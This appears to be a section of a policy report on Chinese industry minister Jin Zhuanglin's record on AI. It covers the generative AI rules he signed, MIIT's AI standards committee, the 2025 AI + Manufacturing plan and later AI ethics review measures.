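Jin is not known to have spoken publicly about AI safety, ethics, misuse or loss of control. But he signed two sets of rules meant to limit harm from AI, and his ministry set up a committee to write AI standards, including some on risk. After he left, the ministry kept most of his industrial policy and made AI safety a small part of it.

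The few texts checked contain no remark by Jin on the risks of AI. They are the Chinese text of his January 2024 interview, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published with its translation; the part of his July 2024 answer that deals with AI, in Qi's edited text; a short story on his CCTV interview by Yuan (2023), a reporter for the trade site JW Insights; and news summaries, not full transcripts, of his appearances at the two NPC sessions. Three web searches pairing his name with AI safety, AI ethics and the 2024 World AI Conference also found no such remark.

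### What "safety" meant in these remarks

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, according to the translation of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Jin often used the word, but not about AI. In the January interview he applied it to supply chains and to China's cybersecurity industry, which he valued at more than 200 billion yuan. In July he listed it as an aim for industry, along with steady growth and upgrading.

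His colleagues at the July briefing used it in similar ways. Xin Guobin talked about factories that make civil explosives, where the ministry wanted machines and robots to replace workers. Zhao Zhiguo talked about telecoms networks and industrial data. Xin was presenting automation as a way to make work safer, which is a different subject from the safety of the automated system.

Jin came closest to a warning about new technology in the January interview. He said China should "pay close attention to disruptive changes" caused by technological breakthroughs, identify the "risk points" and adjust its strategy. But he was discussing industries in which China already leads, so the risk he had in mind was probably that a new technology would end that lead.

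### The rules he signed

Jin signed his first AI regulation on 25 November 2022, less than three months after becoming minister and five days before the release of ChatGPT. The heads of the internet regulator and the police ministry also signed it. The regulation covers "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters media, including deepfakes. The internet regulator was to coordinate oversight, while MIIT, as the telecoms authority, and the police were to supervise services within their own responsibilities.

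He was also one of seven agency heads whose names appear on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, dated 10 July 2023. The internet regulator had adopted the text at its own meeting in May, and the other six agencies agreed to it. According to an official question-and-answer text, the agencies issued the rules because generative AI had brought new economic opportunities but also false information, privacy violations, data security problems and bias.

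The rules commit the state to giving equal weight to development and safety. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the company offering it must stop the output, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. Companies must also take steps to prevent children from becoming dependent on the service. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

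These rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A steelmaker running a model on its own production line would be exempt, as would much of what Jin talked about. The provisions closest to his remarks encourage Chinese companies to develop their own AI chips and software and to share computing power.

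MIIT still had a legal role, since the rules list it among the agencies that must supervise generative AI within their own responsibilities. Jin's signature shows that the ministry accepted this role, but not how much he or his staff contributed to the text.

### Standards and the Shanghai conference

The ministry did more of its own work on technical standards. It issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) with the internet regulator and other bodies. The guidelines cover standards for AI technology and for its use in different industries.

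In December 2024, about two months before Jin lost his post as party secretary, the ministry formed a technical committee to write such standards. According to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024), it had 41 members from research institutes, universities and companies, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. Its responsibilities included large models, datasets, testing and "AI risk". Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* (2024) reports that the committee held its first meeting on 27 December and approved its priorities for 2025.

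It was the ministry's first committee of this kind. Its purpose, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024), was to develop the AI industry and support new industrialization. Risk was one topic in a programme designed mainly to help the industry grow. The two aims can overlap, because a standard test of a model's reliability helps both a factory choosing a supplier and a regulator.

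The ministry also took part in China's AI diplomacy. It was one of nine co-hosts of the World AI Conference and its high-level meeting on global governance, which opened in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, according to *WAIC 2024* (2024), a notice from UNIDO, the United Nations industrial agency. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reported that the conference produced a declaration on AI governance calling for "healthy, orderly and safe development". Jin gave his State Council briefing the day after the conference opened, but the published accounts of his answer on AI do not mention it.

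### Two explanations for his silence

One explanation is that other agencies were mainly responsible for AI risk. The internet regulator led on both sets of rules that Jin signed, and the science minister brought up ethics at the March 2023 session. Other agencies continued to speak about AI risk after Jin left. In *Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development*, Jiang (2025) reported that officials responsible for cyberspace and justice had called for legal limits.

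The other explanation is that the ministry put industrial use first. It had its own duties under the 2023 rules, and people close to it discussed the dangers publicly. In September 2024 Hu Guodong, a party official at a research institute under the ministry, wrote in China Electronics News that China urgently needed a system for governing AI safety. He warned that attackers could corrupt training data or steal models, and cited a security company's finding that deepfake fraud had grown thirtyfold in 2023. He also quoted that summer's Central Committee decision, which called for a system of AI safety supervision.

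The division of responsibilities explains well why Jin did not discuss the content chatbots produce. It is a weaker explanation for his silence on the risks of AI in factories, where a faulty model could damage equipment or injure someone. His ministry was responsible for that area, and he spoke about the benefits at length, so the second explanation seems stronger here. But no reporter is known to have asked him about AI risk, and he may have had no reason to raise it in answers about growth.

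### The 2025 session and the AI Plus opinions

The NPC opened its 2025 session days after Jin lost the party post, and no industry minister spoke at the first Ministers' Corridor on 5 March. Lu Yuanzhen and Li Xiao (2025) reported on the four officials who did speak: the ministers of transport and education and the heads of the market and financial regulators. Luo Wen, who headed the market regulator, said his agency would press online platforms to make their algorithms more transparent.

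That year's Government Work Report promised support for "the extensive application of large-scale AI models", according to Xinhua's *China evolving into AI 'super market' driven by scale, innovation* (2025). The report also listed products to develop, including AI phones and computers, connected electric cars and intelligent robots. By the 2025 session, the Chinese large model DeepSeek had attracted wide attention, and one expert told Xinhua that it showed how much companies could do with cheap computing power.

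In August 2025 the State Council issued a separate policy document, the Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative. In it, the council called for faster use of AI at every stage of industry, from design and trial production to services and management. Fudan University in Shanghai describes the document as promoting AI throughout the economy while strengthening its legal and safety foundations.

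At a State Council briefing on 9 September, vice minister Zhang Yunming said MIIT would respond by working on both the supply of AI technology and its use, according to Huanqiu. The ministry would support advanced computing chips, industrial datasets and humanoid robots, and write a plan for AI in manufacturing. He ended the list by promising research on the safety of large models and help for companies in guarding against ethical risks.

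Zhang also answered a question about factory workers losing their jobs to AI. He accepted that it might replace some repetitive or dangerous jobs, but expected it to raise productivity, make work safer and create many new occupations. He said the ministry would help provide training, but did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or gained.

Jin had answered a question about AI at the same type of briefing fourteen months earlier. Both men spoke mostly about industrial growth, so Zhang's two remarks on risk were a modest change, though they were more than Jin is known to have said on the subject.

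### The "AI + Manufacturing" plan

The ministry and seven other bodies, including the internet regulator, completed the plan that Zhang had promised on 25 December 2025, and MIIT posted it on 7 January 2026. It set these targets for 2027:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- specialised large models covering every industrial sector
- 1,000 industrial "agents", AI systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal
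- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI for other companies to copy
- two or three AI companies with global influence, and 1,000 companies selected as models for others

Much of this, including the pairing of general-purpose models with specialised ones, follows from what Jin said in January 2024. The plan also continued his programme for small firms and encouraged local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models.

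The plan's numbers and detail were new. An appendix covers manufacturing industry by industry. In steelmaking, models would monitor equipment, adjust the production process and predict product quality. In food processing, they would detect dangerous behaviour on the production line. The prominence of agents was also new. Officials were to explore ways of registering them, verifying their identity and managing their access to other systems.

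Two of the plan's 21 numbered items deal with safety and security. One calls for technology to detect deepfakes, protect training data and recognise inputs altered to fool a model. It also aims to reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. The other calls for rules for emergencies, a system to monitor AI risks in industry and give early warning of them, and guidelines for companies on reporting risks and sharing information about them. A separate item on standards includes safety and ethics.

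These measures concern attacks, errors and deception. Neither safety item covers AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, although the proposed controls on agents could help with that. The safety items also have no numerical targets, unlike the plans for models and datasets, so progress on them will be harder to check in 2027.

### Li Lecheng at the 2026 session

Jin's successor, Li Lecheng, spoke to reporters at the Great Hall of the People on 5 March 2026, after the NPC's opening meeting. According to an account published by the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, he discussed the call in that year's Government Work Report for a "two-way pursuit" between AI and manufacturing. He promised faster development of robots, self-driving vehicles and brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine.

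China Daily reported that Jin's July 2024 list had included humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Li put more emphasis on finished products, especially consumer goods such as AI phones, computers and home appliances, and also mentioned farm machinery and medical devices. AI was the main subject of Li's reported remarks, while Jin had mentioned it only in passing in his 2024 Corridor answers.

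The account of Li's remarks does not mention AI safety, but his ministry had published a plan with two items on the subject two months earlier. Not mentioning AI safety at a short press appearance is therefore poor evidence that the ministry was ignoring AI risk, and the same is true of Jin's appearances in 2023 and 2024.

### Ethics reviews

The ministry soon took on a more direct role in AI ethics. In August 2025 it released a draft for public comment, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). On 3 April 2026 it announced a trial guideline issued jointly by ten government departments. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviews of AI projects should consider human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the technology. Reviewers should also check, among other things,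 the criteria for choosing training data.

In May the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, as reported in SMM's *China Launches AI Ethics Review Pilot, Aims for Responsible Innovation and Development* (2026). This work is evidence against the idea that only other agencies handled AI risk, at least by 2026. The change had begun in 2024, before Jin left, with the Central Committee's decision and the standards committee, so his departure probably did not cause it.

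Li's tenure was also short. He became party secretary of Anhui province in September 2026, Xinhua reported, and the NPC's Standing Committee formally removed him as minister on 6 November. At a State Council briefing in July 2026, chief engineer Wang Weiming repeated the ministry's older description of industry as the economy's "ballast", according to China Electronics News. Wang also pointed to strong worldwide demand for AI, and said China's exports of integrated circuits had risen 88.7% by value in the first half of the year.
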